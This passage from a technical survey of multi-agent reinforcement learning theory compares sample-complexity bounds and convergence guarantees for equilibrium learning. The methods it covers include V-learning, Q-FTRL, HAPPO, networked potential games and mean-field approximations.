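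The theorem is also asymmetric, because it guarantees a good policy only for the slow agent. If we pick one of that agent's policies at random from the whole run, its worst-case value is on average within ε of the best possible. To get a policy for the other agent, the agents have to swap roles and run the method again. The number of episodes is polynomial in 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, and a mismatch coefficient. However, the step sizes are proportional to ε^10.5 for the slow agent and ε⁶ for the fast one. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the slow agent moves about 30,000 times more slowly than the fast one and needs about 30 billion episodes to change its policy completely. Daskalakis and colleagues say that these powers can almost certainly be improved.

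Another remedy, the extragradient method, keeps the speeds equal. Both agents take a trial step, then return to their old policies and take the real step using the Q-values from the trial. In matching pennies with η = 0.1, this multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.9616 per update instead of 1.04, so the agents spiral inwards. In experiments by Daskalakis and colleagues, the method also converged in randomly generated games with several states. They could not prove convergence, even for a game with one state in which the actions affect when play stops, because the condition that such proofs usually rely on does not hold there.

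### Many agents with opposed interests

Later work proved that the last policy converges in two-player zero-sum Markov games, using updates that combine a similar look-ahead with an entropy bonus. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) extended this result to N agents on a network. Each agent's reward is the sum of its rewards from two-player games with its neighbours, and all the agents' rewards add up to zero. Play lasts H steps, and the transitions either don't depend on the agents' actions or are a weighted average of separate contributions from agents that are connected to everyone else.

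The entropy bonus makes the equilibrium of the modified game unique and pulls the agents towards it. In matching pennies, even without the look-ahead, shrinking x and y by just over 2% before each step would be enough to turn the outward spiral inwards. As in potential games, the weight τ of the bonus has to be small. Ma sets τ = ε/(2H log m) and η = 1/(16N²H), where m is the largest number of actions any agent has. The error then shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ητ/2 per update, and the last joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium after a number of updates proportional to

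N²H³ log m / ε

up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of agents multiplies this by four. Part of the growth is a matter of units, since an agent with N − 1 neighbours can earn almost N per step. If we measure ε as a fraction of that range, the bound grows linearly with N.

This bound doesn't apply to independent learning, because the agents know the rewards and transition probabilities and reveal their policies to one another after every update. Ma's experiments all used three agents, so they tested the dependence on ε but not on N. The result also requires a fixed number of steps. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar proved in 2023 that in discounted games of this kind, finding a stationary equilibrium, in which the policies don't change over time, is PPAD-hard in general.

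### A weaker target

The lower bounds for static games rule out fast learning of Nash equilibria in general, but they don't apply to coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions from which no agent gains by switching to a fixed policy. In the go-or-wait game, for example, a shared signal could pick one agent at random to go while the rest wait. Everyone would then earn 1, and an agent that ignored the signal would only cause collisions or leave the junction empty. Identical agents that randomise separately could earn at most 0.608.

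Independent learners can find such a distribution in a static game without aiming for it. Suppose they play T rounds, and afterwards no agent could have earned more than ε extra per round by playing one fixed action throughout. The distribution comes from picking one of the T rounds at random and having every agent repeat its action from that round. An agent that switches to a fixed action then gains, on average, what it would have gained per round in the original play, which is at most ε. With small steps, the agents circling in matching pennies approach a coarse correlated equilibrium in this way, although their policies never settle.

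Each agent only has to keep its own regret low, and how hard that is depends on how many actions it has. All the agents learn from the same rounds, so the agent with the most actions determines how many rounds they need.

The guarantee is weak, however, because an agent may know that it would do better with action B every time the signal tells it to play A. The definition allows this as long as no single action is better overall than following the signal. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* that every agent could always be playing an action that is worse than some alternative, whatever the others do. A correlated equilibrium excludes these cases by also requiring that no agent can gain by replacing one recommended action with another.

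### V-learning

In a Markov game, an action also affects the next state, and its worth depends on how everyone will play there. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, handle this by giving each agent a separate small learning problem for every state and step. Each agent keeps an estimated value V_h(s), a visit counter and a policy for each state s and each step h of an episode with H steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every V_h(s) starts at its highest possible value, H + 1 − h, and every policy starts uniform. At step h, each agent does the following:

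1. It observes the state s, draws an action from its policy for s and h, and receives a reward r and the next state s′.
2. It adds 1 to the visit counter, which now reads t.
3. It moves its value estimate towards r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β, giving this new number a weight of (H + 1)/(H + t). The bonus β shrinks as 1/√t and keeps the values of rarely visited states high, which encourages exploration. The agent caps the result at H + 1 − h.
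4. It passes the action and a loss of (H − r − V_{h+1}(s′))/H to a bandit algorithm, which updates the policy for s and h.

A bandit algorithm learns only from the results of the actions it takes. This one must also handle losses that change arbitrarily, because the other agents are learning too. The weight in step 3 favours recent visits, when the estimates for later steps were more accurate. With H = 10, the hundredth visit gets a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in a plain average.

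The agents never store a value for a joint action, and this keeps the bound small. After t visits to a state, an agent with A actions has an error of about √(H³A/t) there. If K episodes visit the S states evenly, each state gets K/S visits at every step, so the error per step is about √(H³SA/K). Adding up H steps gives √(H⁵SA/K), which is ε when

K = H⁵SA/ε²

Jin and colleagues prove this bound up to constant and logarithmic factors, where A is the largest number of actions any agent has. The number of agents appears only inside a logarithm. With H = 10, S = 100, A = 10 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value), the bound is about 10⁸ episodes. For ten agents, the bound for an earlier centralised method is about 10¹⁸ episodes because it includes the number of joint actions.

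Mao and Başar independently proved a similar bound in 2021 with H⁶ in place of H⁵. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reached H⁵ with a version that divides the visits to each state into stages. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts the staged version to games in which an agent's reward depends only on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions. Despite this extra structure, its bound still grows in proportion to the size of the largest action set and to the fifth power of the episode length.

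After training, the agents play policies drawn at random from those they used during training, rather than always playing their latest ones. They first pick a past episode k at random. On reaching a state, they look up its visits before episode k, choose one at random with more weight on recent visits, and play the policies they had then. The episode of that visit becomes the new k for the next step. The agents don't need to communicate during training, but they must share a random seed before they play so that they all choose the same visit.

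The result takes a lot of storage because it depends on policies from the whole training run. In the example, saving every policy after every episode would take 10¹² numbers per agent, and saving only the policies that change would take about 10¹⁰.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the agents can use separate seeds, and the result is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Both agents follow the same rule at the same speed, and the bound has no mismatch coefficient because the bonuses encourage exploration. This guarantee is far better than the one for two learning speeds, though the resulting policies are more complicated.

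### Sum or maximum?

The bound for V-learning has a high power of H. Q-FTRL, a 2022 algorithm by Li and colleagues, reduces it by using a simulator that can sample the next state for any state, step and joint action. Chen and colleagues describe how it samples adaptively from each agent's perspective separately. It finds an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium with a number of samples proportional to

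H⁴ S (A₁ + … + A_N) / ε²

where Aᵢ is agent i's number of actions. They also give a lower bound for every possible method, which has the largest Aᵢ in place of the sum. With two agents the bounds differ by at most a factor of two, apart from constants and logarithms, but with 100 agents that have ten actions each, they differ by a factor of 100.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is tight, because V-learning's sample complexity already depends on the size of only the largest action set, not the others. Comparing the two methods requires converting V-learning's episodes into steps, which adds another factor of H.

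| Method or limit | Source of data | Steps or samples | Growth with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning | Play | H⁶ S max Aᵢ / ε² | Logarithmic |
| Q-FTRL | Simulator | H⁴ S Σ Aᵢ / ε² | Linear |
| Lower bound | Simulator | H⁴ S max Aᵢ / ε² | None |

If all agents have the same number of actions, V-learning's bound is smaller than Q-FTRL's once there are more than about H² agents, or 100 agents when H = 10. V-learning also works without a simulator. No known method has a bound that scales with H⁴ times the size of the largest action set.

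### When the simulator may be wrong

A policy that works in a simulator may fail if the real transition probabilities differ slightly. In a distributionally robust game, each agent i therefore judges a policy by its worst-case return. For each state, step and joint action, the next-state probabilities may differ from the simulator's by up to ρᵢ in total variation distance.

This breaks a step that the earlier methods rely on. Suppose two equally likely joint actions lead to states worth 0 and 1, and the worst case may move half the probability to another state. The worst-case values are then 0 and 1/2, which average 1/4. If we average the transitions first, each state has probability 1/2, and the worst case moves all the probability to the state worth 0, giving a value of 0. Because the result depends on whether we average before or after taking the worst case, a single sampled next state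 can't give an unbiased estimate.

Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solves this by drawing a whole batch of next states for the joint action that the agents chose. Every agent calculates its own worst case from the same batch. With n samples, the average error shrinks as 1/√n, whatever the number of states. The number of samples is then proportional to

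S H⁵ D⁴ max Aᵢ / ε⁴, where D is the largest value of min(H, 1/ρᵢ)

Wang's bound grows as 1/ε⁴ because the number of rounds and the size of each batch both grow as 1/ε². An earlier bound for the same games grows as 1/ε² but also depends on the number of joint actions. With ten actions per agent, H = 10, ρᵢ = 0.1 and ε = 1, Wang's bound is smaller when there are seven or more agents.

### What remains hard

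V-learning produces policies that depend on the step and on the history of play. Stationary policies are much simpler because they depend only on the current state, but Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in 2022 that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a discounted Markov game is PPAD-hard. This is true even for constant accuracy and two agents that take turns. Etesami cites this result as a reason to assume more structure, such as an approximate potential.

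When only one agent acts in each state, a shared signal doesn't help because there are no simultaneous actions to coordinate, so a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium. In a game with a fixed number of steps, we can solve the last step as a static game and work backwards. We can't do this for a stationary policy, because there is no last step to start from and the value of every state depends on a policy we haven't found yet.

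Independent learners can reach policies that depend on the step but not on the history. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang also found a decentralised algorithm for these, which uses shared randomness. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) gives its bound as H¹¹S³ max Aᵢ/ε³. For the earlier example with H = 10 and S = 100, this is about 10¹⁸, compared with 10⁸ episodes for V-learning.

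A second limit is that independent learners may be unable to keep their regret low during training. In static games they can, and an equilibrium follows. In 2023, Foster, Golowich and Kakade proved that this doesn't carry over to Markov games if regret counts all possible deviations, including those that depend on the history. Unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, no polynomial-time algorithm that all agents run independently can guarantee each of them low regret, even if its designer knows the game and there are only a few agents. If the game is unknown, achieving low regret takes a number of episodes exponential in N, however much computation the agents use.

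Neither result applies to V-learning, because its final policies don't have to be stationary and its agents don't have to achieve low regret during training. The second result relies on how hard it is to find a coarse correlated equilibrium that mixes only a small number of joint policies, such as one per training episode. V-learning instead chooses again from its past policies at every step, so it can combine them in exponentially many ways.

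### Games with an approximate potential

Nash equilibria may still be within reach if the game is close to a potential game. In a Markov α-potential game, there is a function Ψ of the joint policy such that

| [Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)] − [Ψ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Ψ(π)] | ≤ α

for every agent i and all policies. When one agent changes its policy, Ψ thus predicts the change in that agent's value with an error of at most α. If α = 0, the game is a Markov potential game.

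Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Markov α-Potential Games* that every finite Markov game belongs to this class for some α. This result is weak by itself. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can ever gain more than 1/(1 − γ), so a constant Ψ always works for α equal to that bound. In matching pennies, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agents can go round all four joint actions, and each switch raises the reward of the agent that makes it from 0 to 1. As in the earlier three-player game, no function can rise at every switch of such a cycle, so α can't be below 1.

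A more useful case is a team whose members share a reward but also each receive a small private one. If each private reward lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and γ = 0.9, an agent that changes its policy can alter its private value by at most 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. The team's value therefore serves as Ψ with α = 0.2, for any number of agents.

At a maximum of Ψ, no agent can gain more than α, since no deviation raises Ψ. Reaching such a point by learning is harder, because the proof for potential games splits a simultaneous update into N single-agent changes, each of which can now add an error of α. If an update normally raises the potential by about ηg², where g is the Nash gap, the argument works only while g is above √(Nα/η). With ten agents, α = 0.001 and η = 0.01, this threshold is 1, so the argument guarantees nothing in a static game with rewards between 0 and 1.

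Etesami's bounds for general Markov α-potential games also contain an error from α, multiplied by other factors, that more play can't remove. The error is smaller if Ψ is a discounted sum of one-step potentials. The agents can then directly estimate how their actions affect Ψ, and the regret bound contains α only once, as an added term.

### How close are random games to potential games?

Bichler and colleagues measured this for static games. They list how much each possible switch by a single agent would change that agent's payoff, then split the list into two perpendicular parts. One part, p, comes from the closest potential game. The other, h, comes from a harmonic game, in which the incentives to switch run in cycles. The potentialness of the game is

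‖p‖ / (‖p‖ + ‖h‖)

Potentialness is 1 for a potential game such as the prisoner's dilemma and 0 for matching pennies. When researchers generated a million games for each combination of numbers of agents and actions, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both the average potentialness and its spread fell as the number of agents or actions increased.

Counting dimensions explains the decline. A potential has one number for each joint action, whereas a game has N payoffs for each. With m actions per agent, the potential part has mᴺ − 1 dimensions out of a total of N(m − 1)mᴺ⁻¹. Independent random payoffs spread evenly over all of them, so the squared length of each part is on average proportional to its number of dimensions. For two actions per agent, this predicts a typical potentialness of about:

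| Agents | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potentialness | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.125 |

For large N, it falls roughly as 1/√N.

Bichler and colleagues then tested whether potentialness predicts learning. They ran multiplicative weights from uniform policies for up to 2,000 updates, with a step size that started at 8 and fell slowly. In games with a strict pure equilibrium, in which any agent would lose by switching alone, learning rarely converged if potentialness was below 0.4 and mostly converged if it was above 0.6. Random starting policies gave the same pattern. Together with the predicted values, this suggests that independent learners would rarely reach a Nash equilibrium in random games with ten or more agents.

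Most real games aren't random, though. A congestion game has a potentialness of exactly 1 with any number of agents. Among the auctions and contests in the study, the all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, had the lowest potentialness. Learning failed in that auction but succeeded in first-price and second-price auctions. These tests used only two agents. Potentialness is hard to compute for larger games because the calculation uses a matrix that grows exponentially with N. For ten agents with five actions each, the matrix would have about 4 × 10¹⁶ entries.

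## Which changes to the protocol weaken the dependence on the number of agents?

Independent learners in a potential game need smaller steps as agents are added, because they all update at once and each chooses its step as if the others would not change their strategies. The error from this assumption shrinks or disappears if the agents take turns, if each interacts with only a few others, or if each responds to the population as a whole.

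### Taking turns

When only agent i updates, the other agents' policies do not change. The two averages in term B, the error from simultaneous updates, are therefore equal, and the error is zero. The potential rises by the amount agent i gains, so the step size no longer has to depend on the number of agents.

In the go-or-wait game, suppose 50 agents all start by waiting and update their policies one at a time. The first agent expects a reward of 1 for going and 0.5 for waiting, so it switches to always going, which raises the reward to 1, the maximum. The other 49 keep waiting because going would cause a collision. Identical agents that updated simultaneously got stuck at a reward of 0.608. Taking turns breaks the symmetry between the agents, but they have to agree on the order in advance.

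The 49 agents that changed nothing still used a turn each. If all agents share a reward between 0 and 1 and switch only for gains above ε, the earlier limit of 1/ε switches still applies. But it can take N turns to reach the next agent that can gain more than ε by switching, so the bound is about N/ε turns. The number of agents now affects the number of turns instead of the step size.

Updating agents one at a time also helps when the potential is only approximate. In a Markov α-potential game, a simultaneous update can add an error of α for every agent, while updating one agent adds an error of only α in total. An agent that gains more than 2α by updating alone therefore raises the approximate potential by at least α. Guo and colleagues proved regret bounds for a scheme in which the agent with the largest improvement updates, but they assumed exact Q-values.

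### Nash coordinate ascent

*When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) presents a turn-based algorithm that learns from play in Markov potential games with episodes of H steps. All policies are deterministic.

1. All agents play their current policies for about H²/ε² episodes, which gives an estimate of each agent's value.
2. Each agent in turn learns a new policy while the others keep their current ones. It uses a single-agent algorithm that explores systematically, which takes about H³SAᵢ/ε² episodes for small ε. It then tests the new policy for about H²/ε² episodes and records its gain.
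3. If the largest gain is above ε/2, the agent with that gain adopts its new policy, and the next pass begins. Otherwise, the algorithm stops.

Let Φ_max be the range of the total potential. There are at most 4Φ_max/ε passes, because every switch raises the potential by at least about ε/4 even after estimation errors. Up to logarithms, the number of episodes is

Φ_max H³ S K/ε³ + Φ_max H³ S² K/ε²

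where K is again the total number of individual actions. If the agents share a reward, Φ_max is at most H and the bound grows linearly with N. Otherwise Φ_max can be as large as NH, and the bound grows as N². For ten agents with ten actions each, a shared reward, H = 10, S = 100 and ε = 1, the two terms are about 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ episodes, still far below the centralised method's 10¹⁸.

The bound scales better with ε than the 1/ε⁵ bound of independent policy gradient, and it has no mismatch coefficient because each agent explores for itself. It also applies to the last joint policy, so the agents can detect when they have finished. However, they have to compare their gains after every pass, and only one agent learns at a time, so with 100 agents each one learns in about 1% of the episodes.

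Song and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of H²K/ε² episodes to find a deterministic equilibrium, even if all agents share a reward. Linear growth with N is therefore unavoidable for deterministic equilibria. The result doesn't rule out faster learning of equilibria in which agents randomise.

### HAPPO

Nash coordinate ascent collects new data for every agent, but heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation (HAPPO) lets all agents update in turn from the same batch. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced HAPPO for agents that share a reward.

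The method relies on an identity that splits the advantage of a joint action into one contribution per agent, where each contribution takes the earlier agents' actions as given. The agents update in a random order. Each one maximises its expected contribution, given the new policies of the agents before it, minus C times the KL divergence from its old policy. The constant is

C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)²

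where A_max is the largest absolute advantage. An agent that keeps its old policy has a contribution and a penalty of zero, so no agent ever has to accept a loss, and the shared value cannot fall. C doesn't contain N. It accounts for the effect of new policies on which states the agents visit, and it vanishes when γ = 0. The agents then simply play best responses in turn.

Kuba and colleagues illustrate the difference between simultaneous and sequential updates with two agents that choose numbers a₁ and a₂ and share the reward a₁a₂. The numbers vary randomly around averages of −0.25 and 0.25, and each agent may shift its average by at most 1. Agent 1 would gain from a higher average and agent 2 from a lower one. If they move at the same time, their averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56. If agent 1 moves first, agent 2 then gains from a higher average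 and moves to 1.25, raising the expected reward to 0.94.

With exact advantages, the policies get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium infinitely often, at least among policies that keep every probability above a fixed minimum, but there is no bound on how long this takes. The practical version also replaces the KL penalty with PPO's clipping, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

In tests on simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents, HAPPO outperformed independent PPO and MAPPO, and its lead grew with the number of agents. But the agents in the two baselines shared parameters, while HAPPO's agents each had their own. Sharing parameters could by itself have lowered the baselines' scores considerably. In one of the paper's examples, the agents earn a reward only if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse. Ten agents that share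 a policy can earn on average at most 0.2% of the best reward. The robot tests therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from having agents take turns updating their policies.

### The cost of reusing data

HAPPO collects its batch with the old policies, so each agent must reweight the samples to account for the agents that have already updated. For each earlier agent, we divide the new probability of the action it took by the old probability, and the weight is the product of these ratios. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, showed that the variance of the resulting estimates can grow exponentially with an agent's position in the update order.

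Suppose every agent has two actions and changes their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4. Each earlier agent then multiplies the average squared weight by 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04. For the hundredth agent, the average squared weight is 1.04⁹⁹ ≈ 49, so it needs roughly 49 times as many samples as the first. If each probability changes by only 0.01, the hundredth agent's average squared weight is about 1.04. In general, the average squared weight stays bounded as the number of agents N grows only if the changes shrink at least as fast as 1/√N, so reusing data brings back the limit that taking turns had removed.

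Le and Ta measured this effect in HAPPO on a simulated ant with eight agents and a humanoid with 17. The largest variances grew roughly exponentially along the update order and reached about a million in the humanoid. Updating the agents in random order at least spreads the problem among them. Le and Ta address it by clipping the weights, and they prove that the clipped method approaches approximate Nash equilibria at a rate of 1/√T over T iterations. It outperformed the baselines in most of their tests.

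Another remedy is to let each agent see the earlier agents' actions before it chooses its own, but then the agents no longer act independently. Making agents wait for one another also takes time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) points out, for example, that HAPPO's updates cannot run in parallel.

### When each agent has few neighbours

Agents can keep moving simultaneously if most of them don't affect one another. Suppose a potential game has one state and rewards between 0 and 1. Each agent has m actions, and its reward depends only on its own action and those of at most k neighbours, where being neighbours is mutual.

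In Alatur and colleagues' proof, agent i misjudges its actions because agents earlier in an imagined order have already switched. Here, only neighbours can cause such an error, and each pair of neighbours contributes once. Writing Δᵢ for agent i's policy change as before,

|B| ≤ Σ ‖Δᵢ‖₁ ‖Δⱼ‖₁ ≤ (k/2) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ‖₁² ≤ (km/2) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ‖²

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. The middle step uses xy ≤ (x² + y²)/2 and the fact that each agent belongs to at most k pairs. For projected Q-ascent, the expected gain A is at least Σᵢ‖Δᵢ‖²/(2η), so the potential cannot fall if η ≤ 1/(km). In this derivation, k replaces N in the step size.

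When each agent has its own reward, the potential can rise by up to N in total. All the agents raise it at the same time, so after a number of updates proportional to km/ε² the average agent has little left to gain, however large N is. The last agent to settle can take much longer, so this doesn't remove the dependence on N everywhere.

Suppose the agents stand in a line and choose A or B. Each receives 0.4 for every neighbour that makes the same choice, plus 0.2 for choosing A. The first agent can only choose A, and the others start with B. The second agent earns 0.4 with B and would earn 0.6 with A, so it begins to switch. The third agent has no reason to switch until the second plays A more than 75% of the time, and each later agent depends on the one before it in the same way. With k = 2, m = 2 and η = 0.25, the switch moves one place along the line about every 36 updates. A line of 100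 agents therefore takes about 3,600 updates, and a line of 1,000 takes about 36,000.

### Networked games

*Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for games with many states. Each agent has a local state that depends on its own actions and its neighbours' states. Its reward depends only on agents within a fixed number of links. Each agent also has a local potential that tracks the values of the agents around it, in place of one potential for the whole game.

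With exact gradients, the step size is (1 − γ)³/(6n), where n is the number of agents in the largest relevant neighbourhood. Apart from an error for influences from outside the neighbourhood, the number of updates is proportional to

M² m n D / ((1 − γ)³ c² ε²)

Here D is the range of the local potentials, c is the best-action probability and M is the largest value of 1/d(s). N doesn't appear, but there are two reasons to be careful with this result.

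The bound applies to each agent's average gap over the run, whereas Nash regret averages the largest gap at each update. In the line of 1,000 agents, each agent can gain only during a short part of the run, so its average gap is below 0.001. But some agent can gain at least 0.04 at every update until the switch reaches the end. Zhou and colleagues note that the two measures can differ by a factor that depends on the number of agents.

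The other problem is that the bound still depends on N through M, although N doesn't appear in it explicitly. The state s lists every agent's local state, so N agents with two local states each have 2ᴺ global states. The visit shares d(s) add up to 1, so M is at least 2ᴺ and the bound grows exponentially with N. For 20 agents, M² is more than 10¹².

One change is to have each agent observe only the states of agents within a chosen number of links. This works because influence travels one link per step and discounting reduces the value of later steps. If rewards depend only on direct neighbours, keeping the error in the Q-values below 0.1 requires 6 links when γ = 0.5 but 51 when γ = 0.9. In many networks, 51 links would reach every agent. The version of this method that learns from play has a sample complexity of order 1/ε⁴, but some error remains however long the agents play.

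### Agents with separate dynamics

In some games, agents affect one another's rewards but not one another's states. For example, transmitters that share a radio channel have separate queues, but their signals interfere. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies such games when agents don't communicate and each sees only its own actions, its rewards and noisy observations of its own state.

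Each agent treats its last w observations and the actions between them as its state. While all policies stay fixed, it estimates the transition probabilities between these states and the rewards they bring. It then moves its policy partway towards the actions that look best under these estimates. All agents update their policies simultaneously, with step sizes proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of agents.

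The proof assumes that the rewards at every step have a potential, that old information becomes irrelevant exponentially fast, that every observation has probability at least β in every state, and that the agents visit the windows that matter for their best responses often enough. Under these assumptions, the number of policy updates is proportional to N⁴/ε², so doubling the number of agents multiplies that number by 16.

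The number of episodes is much larger because the agents have to see so many different windows. The bound on it is quasi-polynomial. Among other factors, it contains a power of N/(βε) whose exponent grows as log(1/(βε)), so for a fixed accuracy it is polynomial rather than exponential in N. But the bound can still be too large to be practical. For ten agents with two actions, two observations, H = 10, w = 5, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 10³⁴ episodes per policy update, even with the most favourable visiting factor and no constants.

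Each agent's states depend only on its own policy, so the visiting factor here, unlike M in the networked bound, describes one agent at a time. It therefore doesn't automatically grow with N.

Separate dynamics can help even when the game has no potential function. Etesami earlier proved polynomial bounds for independent learners in such games, using a weaker measure than Nash regret. The exponential lower bounds for static games imply that some weakening is necessary in general.

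### Replacing the others with a population

Mean-field methods summarise the other agents by the share of the population that takes each action in each state. For example, an agent's reward can depend on how many others chose a road, but not on which ones did. The agents must therefore be interchangeable, which is why, according to Yang and Liu, mean-field methods don't suit systems with many different kinds of agent.

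The approximation ignores random variation in the population and the agent's own effect on it. Suppose N agents each choose an action with probability x. The actual share typically differs from x by at most 1/(2√N), and one agent can change it by 1/N. If the reward changes by at most L times any change in the share, the mean-field value of an action is therefore wrong by at most

L (1/(2√N) + 1/N)

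An exact equilibrium of the mean-field game is then an ε-Nash equilibrium of the real game, with ε equal to twice this error. For L = 1, ε falls from 0.12 with 100 agents to about 0.01 with 10,000, so the approximation improves as agents are added.

The same condition limits the error from agents moving simultaneously. One agent's switch changes another's reward by at most L/N, so each of the roughly N²/2 pairs of agents contributes very little. Summing over the pairs as before gives |B| ≤ (L/2) Σᵢ‖Δᵢ‖₁², which has no factor of N.

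In a static potential game of this kind, agents can use large steps and still learn independently. Take the earlier game in which N drivers choose between two roads and a driver on a road with k users receives 1 − k/N. Suppose all drivers start with the same policy and know their exact averaged Q-values. If x is their probability of taking the first road, one update of projected Q-ascent gives

x′ − 1/2 = (1 − η(N − 1)/N)(x − 1/2)

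With a step size of η = 1 and 100 drivers, a single update moves x from 0.9 to 0.504 and reduces the Nash gap from 0.71 to 0.004. Under Alatur and colleagues' theorem, the step size for this game would be only 0.0001. The drivers don't need to see the population share, because their averaged Q-values reflect it.

### When the mean-field approximation fails

The mean-field approximation fails when rewards depend on the exact number of agents who take an action. In the go-or-wait game, the reward falls from 1 to 0 when a second agent goes, although the share of agents going rises by only 1/N. The reward's Lipschitz constant L is therefore at least N, which makes the error bound useless. Nobody going and one agent going are also the same in a mean-field model, since both are a share of zero in an infinite population. Everyone waiting could therefore be an equilibrium in the model, although it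 isn't one in the real game.

Small errors can also grow over time. With 10,000 agents, the share varies by up to about 0.005. If the transitions double any deviation at each step, it exceeds 0.5 after seven steps, and the mean-field prediction is no longer useful. Quadrupling the number of agents halves the initial deviation, which delays this failure by only one step, so the number of agents needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with episode length.

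| Change | Main assumption | Added information | Dependence on N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, with new data for each agent | Markov potential game | Order of turns and every agent's gain | Episodes grow as N for shared rewards, up to N² otherwise |
| Taking turns, with shared data | Shared reward | Order of turns, joint advantages and earlier agents' probability ratios | Variance can grow exponentially unless policy changes shrink |
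| Few neighbours | At most k relevant neighbours | None in static games; nearby agents' states in networked games | k replaces N in the step size, but settling can still take N times as long |
| Separate dynamics | Rewards with a potential, states that evolve separately | None | Updates grow as N⁴ in the partially observable case |
| Mean field | Interchangeable agents, each with a small effect | Population shares, or exact averaged Q-values | Approximation error falls as 1/√N in static games |
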